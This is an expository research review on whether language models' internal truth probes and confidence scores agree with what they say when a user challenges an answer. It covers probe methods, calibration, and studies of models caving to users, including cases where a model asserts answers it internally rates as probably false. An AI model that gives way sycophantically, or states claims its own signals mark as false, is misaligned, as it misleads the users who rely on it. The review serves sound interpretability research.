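# Comparing a language model's internal truth and confidence signals with what it says when challenged

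## The measurements and the comparison they serve

Language models sometimes state a falsehood and then repeat it when questioned. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". The user challenges the answer by asking "Are you sure?", and the model reaffirms it by replying that the capital is Sydney. Researchers try to explain such reaffirmations by comparing them with measurements of the computation that produced them.

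The repetition alone shows very little about why the model gave the same answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each by predicting what comes next in all the text so far. After the challenge, that text includes its own "Sydney". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model typically has no explicit way of telling tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied, so it continues its earlier answer as it would any other text. The model may repeat "Sydney" because it drew again on what it learned about Australian cities in training and reached the same answer. It may equally do so because "Sydney" is the most likely continuation of a conversation in which the assistant has just said "Sydney". The third possibility, and the most interesting, is that something inside the model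 marks the claim as doubtful or false but the reply asserts it anyway.

Models usually fail to correct wrong answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four leading models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?". The models gave 294 wrong first answers in total and corrected 35. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, corrected 10 of its 69 wrong answers. The other 59 stayed wrong, though the answers themselves may have changed, since the scoring recorded only right or wrong. GPT-5.2 also gave up 72 of its 133 correct answers when asked the same question, a failure known as caving. These results cover only the models' behaviour. The makers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 do not release the models' weights, so outsiders who want to study internal signals have to use open models, which are mostly smaller.

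### Hidden states and truth probes

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, computed from that vector and those of earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, including Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces 320 hidden states for a ten-token sentence. Because no token's vector draws on later tokens, the model can compute something about a whole statement only at the statement's end or after it. Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at the last word or the full stop.

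In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it supply the label TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. The output shifted towards TRUE when they replaced states over the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), or the last token before the label. The states at the end of the statement seemed likely to summarize whether it was true, so they trained their probes there.

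A truth probe is a classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a number between 0 and 1. The linear version computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a hidden state of only two numbers, h = (1, −0.5), with w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5, w·h + b is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p is 0.73. To find w and b, researchers collect statements whose truth value they know and save the model's hidden state for each one. They then fit a logistic regression, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts w and b until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. Finally, they test the result on statements they held back.

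A simpler way to get the weights is to average the hidden states of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing, and they favor it because of a problem with logistic regression, which fits the boundary that best separates the training examples. If some other property of the statements overlaps with truth in the hidden states, the regression direction tilts away from the one along which truth varies to reduce the interference. The tilted direction still sorts statements well, and on the larger models the two methods classified about equally well. But when the researchers added each direction to hidden states, the mass-mean direction usually had the greater effect on whether the model called a statement true.

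A probe's labels matter at least as much as its formula. Marks and Tegmark labelled free-standing statements as true or false and excluded question answering. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) labelled a model's own first answers as correct or incorrect and averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each answer. Both probes are loosely called truth probes, but they may not detect the same property. Researchers also disagree on which layer to use. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model, while Tran used the last layer. Tran then froze the probe, so its weights stayed fixed when the user spoke again. Comparing scores from before and after the challenge would make little sense if the probe were refitted in between, because the scores would come from different probes.

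### Confidence scores

Confidence scores come from the model's output and need no classifier. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Any confidence score computed from such probabilities is called a logit-based confidence.

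To score an answer of several tokens, researchers combine the tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Each further token would shrink the product, so long answers would tend to look doubtful. To correct for this, researchers take the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which here is the cube root, about 0.71. This measure is called length-normalized sequence likelihood.

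Even with that correction, the score measures how expected a wording is, and expected wording can be false. Azaria and Mitchell report that OPT-6.7b, an open model released by Meta, assigned "The Earth is flat like a pancake" about 13 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", although the false sentence is longer. They suspect this is because the flat-Earth sentence appears in the training data.

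P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model a new question. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and take the probability of option A. If the logits for the two letters are 2 and 1, P(True) is 0.73. Details of the procedure can affect the number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) asks the question in a fresh chat and averages the score over both orders of the two options, in case the model favours a letter. Even then, the paper treats the score as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on labelled items. The fresh chat matters here because a P(True) question asked inside the conversation comes after the user's challenge, which can then affect the score directly.

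Verbalized confidence is what the model states when someone asks how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) up to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The model's stated confidence is generated text, so whatever shapes its other replies, including a trained habit of deferring to users, can shape it too. Tran found that these truth and confidence measurements disagree on the same transcript, which suggests that they don't all track a single underlying quantity.

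### Ranking and calibration

Researchers evaluate these scores against the known answers. They need more than one metric because a score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a probability.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

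Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, we group the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, if six of ten answers at confidence 0.8 are right, the gap is 0.2, and if five of ten answers at 0.6 are right, the gap is 0.1. The ECE for all twenty answers is 0.15.

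A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the degenerate case of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer, which gives it an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A model can also have a high ECE and still rank its answers well. Kadavath and colleagues found that models with further training on human preferences looked badly calibrated, and that dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this. In the two-option example, the division turns 0.73 into 0.60. It preserves the order of such two-option scores, so their AUROC does not change. If a model's raw confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 after "Are you sure?", the fall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right at each of those levels,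 both before and after a challenge.

### Reply and reading together

Once researchers have a reply and an internal reading, the two can combine in four ways. The usual interpretations are these:

| | Reading favours the original claim | Reading goes against the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reaffirms** | Conviction; if the claim is false, an honest mistake | The model "knows better" and asserts the claim anyway |
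| **Model gives way** | Sycophancy: the model defers to the user and keeps its view inside | A real change of mind |

Divergence means that an internal measurement contradicts what the model is asserting. It covers the top right cell and typically the bottom left one. The bottom left cell is the familiar explanation of caving. Saadat and Nemzer suggest, for instance, that a model might know the right answer internally but give another because it expects the user to prefer it. They took no internal measurement that could support this, and the two cells in the bottom row look the same from the transcript alone.

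The interpretations are less secure than they look in the table. One reason is that they depend on a threshold between "for" and "against", and 0.5 is not always the right one. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, it labelled roughly 70% of them true, while human judges accepted just under half. With the classifier on the 28th layer, raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy from 64% to 71%. A reading of 0.7 on a model's own reply would count as support at the first threshold but as opposition at the second.

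The comparison also depends on which claim the reading is about. If the model first says "Sydney" and then gives way and says "Canberra", a probe applied to the tokens of the new answer gives a reading for Canberra, and the reading for Sydney has to be inferred or measured separately. The reading may also track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges about its own probes, but words such as "conviction" and "knows better" assume that it reflects a belief.

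### How the comparison began

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, measured models' confidence from their outputs. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming, and then asked each model for P(True), the probability that its own answer was true. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5.

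Azaria and Mitchell looked for a truth signal in models' hidden states. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small nonlinear neural network on the hidden states for five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7B. When prompted with a few examples, OPT-6.7b itself judged about 54% of the same statements correctly, barely better than chance. Much of the talk of models "knowing" that they are wrong comes from this gap.

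That finding has not held up in general. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the same set of statements through Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUROC of at least 0.96 from each of three methods: a linear probe, a neural network and P(True). On simple factual statements in their original wording, a better model does about as well as its probes when questioned properly. OPT-6.7b may have seemed to have hidden knowledge in good part because it was a weak model that had trouble with the question format.

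Marks and Tegmark addressed a different concern, that a probe might detect something that merely accompanies truth. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing "not". An obvious alternative to truth was plausibility, since true sentences also tend to be probable. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, where this relation reverses. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. For their negated translation statements, truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B correlated at −0.89. Probes trained only to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such data. Probes trained on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their opposites, were over 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary in the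 two larger models. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than plausibility. It doesn't rule out other explanations, and Marks and Tegmark say that with simple and uncontroversial statements they cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed".

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of disagreements between a model's internal signals and its output. They tested two older open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and obtained two answers to each question. One came from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers (the query), and the other from a linear probe on its last hidden state. The probe was always more accurate, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the query 61.8% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 88.6% and 84.1% on SciQ (science exam questions), and 71.0% and 50.4%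 on CREAK (factual assertions).

Some earlier writers had concluded from results like these that models lie. Liu and colleagues asked how confident each side was when the two disagreed. They cut both probabilities at one third and two thirds, which gives a grid of nine cells, and named the disagreements by where they fell:

- *Confabulation*: the query is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure.
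- *Heterogeneity*: the query and the probe are each better on a different part of the questions, so that one is right where the other is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, and they disclaim any suggestion of intent.

In most disagreements between the query and the probe, at least one of them gave an uncertain result. "Deception" appeared in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. A weighted average of probe and query beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and question set, so the probe did not capture all the useful information in the model.

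The comparison also favoured the probe. The probe learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without any, using a single prompt template. The model's 50.4% on CREAK seems more likely to come from a bad prompt than from concealment. When Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its stated answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

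In the Sydney case, a probe reading of 0.45 with a firm "yes" falls in the same top right cell of the four-way table as a reading of 0.02. Liu and colleagues would class the first as confabulation and only the second as a candidate for "deception". However, they asked each question only once, and no user pushed back.

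## Truth probes followed across a user's challenge

Liu and colleagues compared probes with answers to single questions. Tran ran the most direct experiment that makes this comparison in a conversation. Tran varied only the user's second message, scored the model's first and second answers with a frozen probe, and took three confidence scores from the same conversations.

### What the user does and what the user supplies

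A user who writes "That's wrong, it's Canberra" denies the model's answer and supplies another. If the model then changes its answer, either the denial or the supplied answer could be the cause. Tran therefore separates what the user does (ask again, agree or deny) from the answer the user supplies (correct, wrong or none).

The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model made by Alibaba, on 200 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA. It got 119 right and 81 wrong at the first attempt. From those same first answers, the conversations then continued in different ways:

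| User's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 |
| Denial, no answer supplied | 12 | 71 |
| Denial plus the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| The correct answer alone | 57 | 10 |
| Denial plus a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |
| A wrong answer alone | 1 | 77 |

Most wrong answers became right when the user supplied the correct answer, whether or not the user also called the first answer wrong. The exact wording of the messages mattered little. Across 27 everyday rewordings, an average of 2.6% of items went from wrong to right when the user named no answer, compared with 27.5% when the user named the correct one.

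Tran concludes that the string, not the stance, changes the model's answer. That is fair for repairs but too strong as a general claim. After a bare "I think that's wrong", the model gave up 71 of its 119 correct answers, so denial alone has a large effect even though it doesn't point the model to another answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for two even smaller models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under several kinds of pushback, and reached the correct answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the episodes that began with a wrong one.

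Independent evidence also supports treating the two parts of a message separately. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models. They ranked the models by how often each flipped its answer when the user asserted the opposite verdict, and again by how often each did so when the user only challenged the answer. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

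However, the low repair rates may depend on short replies. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four open models' multiple-choice answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, while caving rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. Tran's messages mostly ask for a brief answer, and Tran makes no claim about models that reason step by step before replying.

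### Four measurements of the same conversations

Tran rescales the hidden state of each second answer with the mean and variance of the first-turn training set before the probe scores it, so the rescaling does not adapt to the later turn either. The table shows the average change from the first answer to the second over all 200 items.

| User's second message | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
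|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Denial plus a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Denial plus the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

No two columns show the same pattern. When asked the question again, the model states less confidence, but its likelihood and probe score rise and P(True) hardly changes. When given the correct answer, the model also states less confidence, even though its accuracy rises from 59.5% to 84.5%.

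The table has no row for the empty challenge. For that message, the paper's main text reports the counts above, an accuracy of 30% and a fall of 0.16 in verbalized confidence, but no probe reading. This is unfortunate because denying an answer without offering another is the plainest form of challenge, and 69 of the 81 wrong answers stayed wrong after it. The nearest substitute is the re-ask, which is mild because it tells the model to keep its answer "unless you are sure you were wrong".

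Averages over all items also obscure most of what happened, because they mix answers that changed with answers that did not. All 81 wrong answers stayed wrong after the re-ask. On these answers, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average and P(True) rose by 0.012. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions (one question appears twice in the sample).

All 81 second answers were still wrong; 14 differed from the first answer and 67 were identical to it. The identical answers are the clearest cases of reaffirmation in the experiment. The probe rose by 0.397 on them, slightly more than the 0.318 on the answers that changed. Because the identical answers use the same words both times, the rise must come from the text before them, which now includes the model's first answer and the user's message. The user's attitude seems to matter little, since the probe rose by 0.384 when the user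 said the wrong answer was correct and by 0.383 for the re-ask.

The probe separated its training answers almost perfectly, with wrong ones scoring close to 0, so an average rise of 0.38 puts the repeated errors at roughly 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the average score would still classify the claim as false, though much less firmly than before. P(True) ranked correct answers above wrong ones well in both turns. P(True) therefore suggests that the model represents its repeated errors as about as doubtful as before, while the probe suggests that it represents them as less doubtful.

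The model's statements diverge from its internal signals much more clearly when it gives in to the user. In the 30 cases where the user supplied a wrong answer and the model gave up a correct one, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average. Since P(True) cannot exceed 1, it averaged at most 0.155 for the new answers, so the model was asserting answers that it rated as very probably false when asked about them directly. The probe's score also fell in such cases, by 0.35 in a follow-up analysis.

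### Errors the model keeps and errors it adopts

When the user denied the model's answer and supplied a wrong one, the probe rose by 0.27 on the "stay-wrong" group, the items the model got wrong both before and after the challenge. This figure does not show how the probe responds when the model reaffirms its answer, because the group may include errors the model took over from the user, and Tran does not separate these from the errors the model defended. For example, if the model first says "Sydney", the user insists on "Melbourne", and the model agrees, the item counts as "stay-wrong" even though the model has abandoned its claim. This is less of a concern after a re-ask, when a wrong answer that stays wrong is usually the same answer.

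The 16 items that stayed wrong after the user supplied the *correct* answer are more useful, because the model did not end up with the answer it was offered and the probe score also rose by 0.27. These items come closest to showing a model repeating its error after an explicit correction, but there are very few of them, and some may have moved to a different wrong answer.

Tran also tried to correct the 81 errors that remained after the re-ask. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two, and asking it in a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer at the third turn corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The fresh-chat result is less informative than it looks because the model always picked its most probable token, so it should mostly repeat its original answer when asked the same question in an empty chat. Still, the result confirms that these errors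 do not depend on the model's earlier answers in the conversation.

Errors that a model adopts under pressure may disappear in a new conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings and pressed a specific false answer on it for up to four turns, stopping if it gave in. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions. When asked again, it answered 8% of those 300 correctly in the same conversation and 89% in a new one. The gap depends heavily on the model. Qwen 3.5 4B recovered 93% of its lost answers in the same conversation. Dutta and colleagues took no internal readings and caution that identifying an internal representation of the fact would require separate evidence. But their results show why a probe study should separate errors adopted under pressure from errors the model makes in any setting.

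A final option in Tran's experiment let the model abstain if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the correct answers it had kept. The 62% rate shows that the prompt made the model very cautious. But the difference between the rates suggests that the model had some information about which of its answers were unreliable, even though it had repeated them when told to answer again.

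### Whether the probe follows the answer the model keeps

Tran argues that if the probe measured truth, its score would rise only when a wrong answer became correct. The score also rose when the model kept its wrong answer, so Tran calls the probe a "persistence readout", meaning that its score is associated with whatever answer the model keeps. Tran uses the term only to describe this association and makes no claim about psychology or cause. Tran relates the idea to single-turn work by Kumaran (2026), which found that a model's stated confidence predicted its later commitment to an answer better than it predicted correctness.

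The rise in probe scores on wrong answers may be a result of overfitting. The main analysis scored the same questions it had used to fit the probe. With thousands of weights and only 200 answers, the fit placed wrong answers near 0 and correct ones near 1. Since a score near 0 can only go up, any disturbance of the hidden states in the second turn, whatever its cause, would show up as a rise on wrong answers.

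As a check, Tran fitted 100 probes to randomly shuffled labels. Their average change on the persistent errors was close to zero on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.383 for the real probe. This is limited evidence that the rise is more than a general blurring of the scores, because a shuffled probe starts some of those errors near 0 and others near 1, and movements away from the two ends would cancel out. The reported averages give a better reason to doubt that blurring alone explains the rise. The 81 persistent errors rose by an average of 0.38, which accounts for the whole average rise of 0.15 over 200 items, so the originally correct answers hardly moved on balance. Blurring should have pulled them down.

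The best check for overfitting is to score questions the probe has never seen. Tran refitted the probe in five rounds, each time leaving out a group of questions and scoring only those. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores on persistent errors still rose by 0.321 after a re-ask (interval 0.255 to 0.389), and no shuffled probe reached that figure. Overfitting alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, at least in this model.

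The rise does not extend far beyond this model. Llama-3-8B showed a rise of 0.201 on unseen questions, but only after a repair to the data. The model had kept repeating its answer instead of ending its turn, which inflated the original figure to 0.865. On Qwen2-7B the rise was only 0.067, with an interval that includes zero. On Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the score fell. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell by 0.100 after a re-ask and rose by 0.117 after agreement. These probes had learned something, since on every model they still ranked unseen first answers by correctness, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.85, but their scores did not rise when the model repeated an error. Before this check on unseen questions, the rise had appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, which shows that scores on training questions can be misleading.

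Even on Qwen2.5-7B, "persistence" does not describe the readings very well, because the probe rose by 0.64 when the model replaced a wrong answer with the correct one. The readings also don't fit the idea that the probe follows whatever answer the model currently gives, because it fell when the model adopted a wrong answer from the user. A truth probe would show both movements. Only the rise when the model repeated a wrong answer goes against truth, so the case for another interpretation depends on those repeated errors.

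The reported averages suggest that keeping an answer under pressure does not reliably raise its probe score. When the user denied the answer and supplied a wrong one, the average score fell by 0.03 over all items, although it rose by 0.27 for the 81 errors. In the follow-up, the average score fell by 0.35 for the 30 correct answers the model gave up. Together, these figures imply an average fall of about 0.2 for the 89 correct answers it kept. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two fits.

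The probe score also doesn't predict which errors a model will keep after being given the correct answer. Tran tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, using the probe score after the re-ask, and found AUROCs of 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, all compatible with guessing. If the probe measured the model's commitment to its answer, it should arguably have done better, although the test did not include the model with the strongest persistence effect.

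I would therefore be inclined towards something more modest

 than either label: on Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained to recognize correct first answers also responds to repetition.

Why it does so is unclear. Repeated answers are easy for the model to predict, and correct first answers also tend to be predictable, so the probe might have learned predictability. Among the persistent errors, however, changes in the probe's score were only weakly related to changes in likelihood (rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.27). The probe might also have learned surface features of the answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text match or beat hidden-state probes in ordinary generation, and that rough correctness labels can create a probe signal that survives transfer tests. Tran's labels are rough in this way because they come from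 string matching, which marks "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" as correct when the right answer is Hopper. Surface features might well explain what the probe learned, but they can't explain why its score changed on 67 answers whose text stayed the same. A planned control, which would have rescored the answers without the surrounding conversation, failed because the rerun did not reproduce the stored hidden states closely enough.

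The change also made the probe worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the user denied the answer and supplied a wrong one, the probe's AUROC on unseen questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649. The AUROC of P(True) rose slightly, from 0.852 to 0.862. That of verbalized confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, and that of likelihood fell from 0.852 to 0.630. After such a message, P(True) would have been much better than this probe for finding errors.

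Tran attributes the probe's decline to persistence. Another possible explanation is that hidden states carry the same information about correctness after the challenge, but in a form that a probe fitted to first answers no longer detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results from a frozen probe alongside those from refitted ones before interpreting such differences as a change in the model's representation. Tran fitted a probe to states after the re-ask, and the persistent errors still rose. But Tran's main text does not report how well a refitted probe ranks answers after the user supplies a wrong one, which is the comparison needed here.

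All of these probe results are exploratory. Before the pilot, Tran registered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. The first was that the frozen probe would predict correctness better than verbalized confidence after misleading persuasion. Its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second was that verbalized confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's score did not, but verbalized confidence fell by 0.17. The persistence idea came from the data afterwards. Two later registered studies tested how to repair persistent errors, but neither tested what the probe measures.

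### Other internal readings around a challenge

Most other studies train their probes to predict whether the model will stick to its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains a linear probe on Gemma 3 4B to predict at each turn whether the answer will change at the next.

Lee used such labels to test whether keeping an answer has the same internal signal whether the answer is right or wrong. Lee trained a probe only on wrong first answers, to separate those the model kept from those it corrected. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the user's challenge, before any reply. Lee then tested whether it could also separate correct first answers the model kept from those it gave up. If a single tendency to keep or change answers drives both cases, the probe should transfer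 to correct answers.

On all three models tested, a probe on the hidden states before the reply predicted whether the model would keep its answer when replies were short, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.69 depending on the model and layer. It also improved on predictions from the model's first-turn confidence. With 1,024-token replies, it no longer improved on those predictions for any of the three. The hidden states come before the reply, so they can't depend on its length. The difference came from how the model's reasoning then settled the matter. This is better evidence than Tran's for a signal of persistence, because the labels concern persistence directly. It also suggests that the signal may govern quick answers, such as those in Tran's experiment, and lose its influence when a model works through the question again.

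Signals available before the user objects partly predict which correct answers a model will abandon. Lee combined the model's first-turn confidence with a probe on the hidden state just before the first answer. On Qwen3-4B with long replies, adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.797 for confidence alone to 0.841. Three of four such runs showed a gain of about this size, and the smallest run showed none.

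Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to tell whether a model caved or held its answer after the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". On Gemma-3-4B their best probe reached 99.6% accuracy. The paper's example dialogues include the model's second answer, so a probe on states from that part could do well just by detecting an apology. More interestingly, the direction they found overlapped little with "truthful" directions from earlier work. That would fit the view that holding an answer and representing it as true are separate inside the model. But comparisons between directions are fragile. Lee withdrew a similarity score of 0.785 between two directions after shuffled labels produced scores of 0.6 to 0.9.

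There is little evidence on reaffirmed errors because research on sycophancy focuses on models that give in when challenged and mostly discards cases in which a model repeats a falsehood. For example, when Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma-3-4B on questions that invite common misconceptions, 36% of its answers were wrong both before and after the challenge. This was the largest group, ahead of the 21% that went from right to wrong, but the researchers set it aside as out of scope.

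Some of that research claims that models register an error while asserting it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, examined attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The same small set of heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong both when the model judged the statement alone and when a user pressed it to agree. This is consistent with the very low P(True) that Tran found for wrong answers adopted from the user. In both studies the falsehood came from the user, so neither shows that a model has such a signal about its own errors, which it may make because nothing in it marks the answer as wrong.

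Another speaker's assertion may also change the internal reading itself. In *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions*, Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026) studied two language models working together through dialogue. According to Tran, they show that one partner's assertion can shift the other model's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that such representations can change greatly in longer conversations. Tran thinks the persistence result agrees with Sarkar and colleagues' finding. That may be right for repeated errors, because the model's own first answer is also an assertion in the conversation, and the probe scores that answer higher once it has been stated. But the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B adopted from the user were also asserted in the conversation,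 first by the user and then by the model, and they scored lower than the correct answers they replaced.

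## Confidence read from output probabilities when the user pushes back

In Tran's experiment, the likelihood of Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose when the user asked again without adding any information. This is the main difficulty in using logit-based confidence to judge a reaffirmed claim. A high probability may mean that what the model learned in training supports the answer, or that the answer is already in the conversation and the model can repeat it.

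Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 when it first answers and 0.9 when it repeats the answer after the user asks "Are you sure?". If researchers score "Sydney" again after the original question alone, they still get 0.6, because the model assigns the same probability to the same word after the same text. The rise of 0.3 therefore comes entirely from the text added after the question, which contains the model's first answer and a user message with no facts about Australia. The same reasoning applies whenever the model repeats its answer word for word.

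Lee found an extreme case of repetition in OLMo-2 7B, an open model. When Lee made its second reply begin with "The answer is (", the words that had introduced its first answer, the model never changed an answer, right or wrong. When it could write freely before answering, it gave up 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones. Its consistency in the first format therefore can't be used to judge how well supported any of those answers were.

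### Hiding the first answer from the model

Removing the model's own answer is one way to find out how much it contributes. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They asked it 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. They divided the logits for the two option letters by 3.3 to calibrate them, then computed confidence from the results.

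A second prompt then asked for a final answer. It either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree with the first answer, disagree with it, or give no answer (neutral advice). Each question went through all 36 combinations. The researchers tracked the model's confidence in its first choice, even when it finally chose the other option.

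Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. Under neutral advice with the answer shown, Gemma never changed its answer. Showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21.

Kumaran and colleagues compared these confidence scores with those of an ideal observer. If the model's confidence in its first choice is p and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

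p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is 0.63, so the observer should keep its answer. Its own earlier answer should make no difference, because it is not a new piece of evidence. The table shows how far Gemma's average confidence in its first choice was above or below the ideal:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.00 | +0.21 |
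| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The model made two opposing errors. It became more confident when it saw its own answer, and it lost too much confidence when someone disagreed. When both applied, the errors largely cancelled out, so a confidence score that looks reasonable after a challenge may result from both.

Initial confidence still predicted changes of mind. When the first answer was hidden and the advice was neutral, Gemma changed its answer steadily less often as its confidence rose. Under opposing advice, the rate of switching dropped sharply instead. Gemma switched in most cases until its initial confidence reached 0.77, 0.92 or 0.96, for advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% respectively. An ideal observer would stop switching as soon as its confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy. The result for the 50% adviser is the strangest, since an adviser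 who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information.

To test whether Gemma was just copying its visible answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors, compared with 8.8% of its own answers. This rules out blind copying when the correct answer is obvious, but copying might still contribute when the model has weak evidence about a latitude.

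In a further control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. The effect disappeared, with change rates of 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer was not enough to make Gemma stick to it. Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive for self-consistency, as in people who defend choices they have already made. That may go further than the data, because a model trained on conversations in which assistants usually stand by their answers might behave the same way without such a drive.

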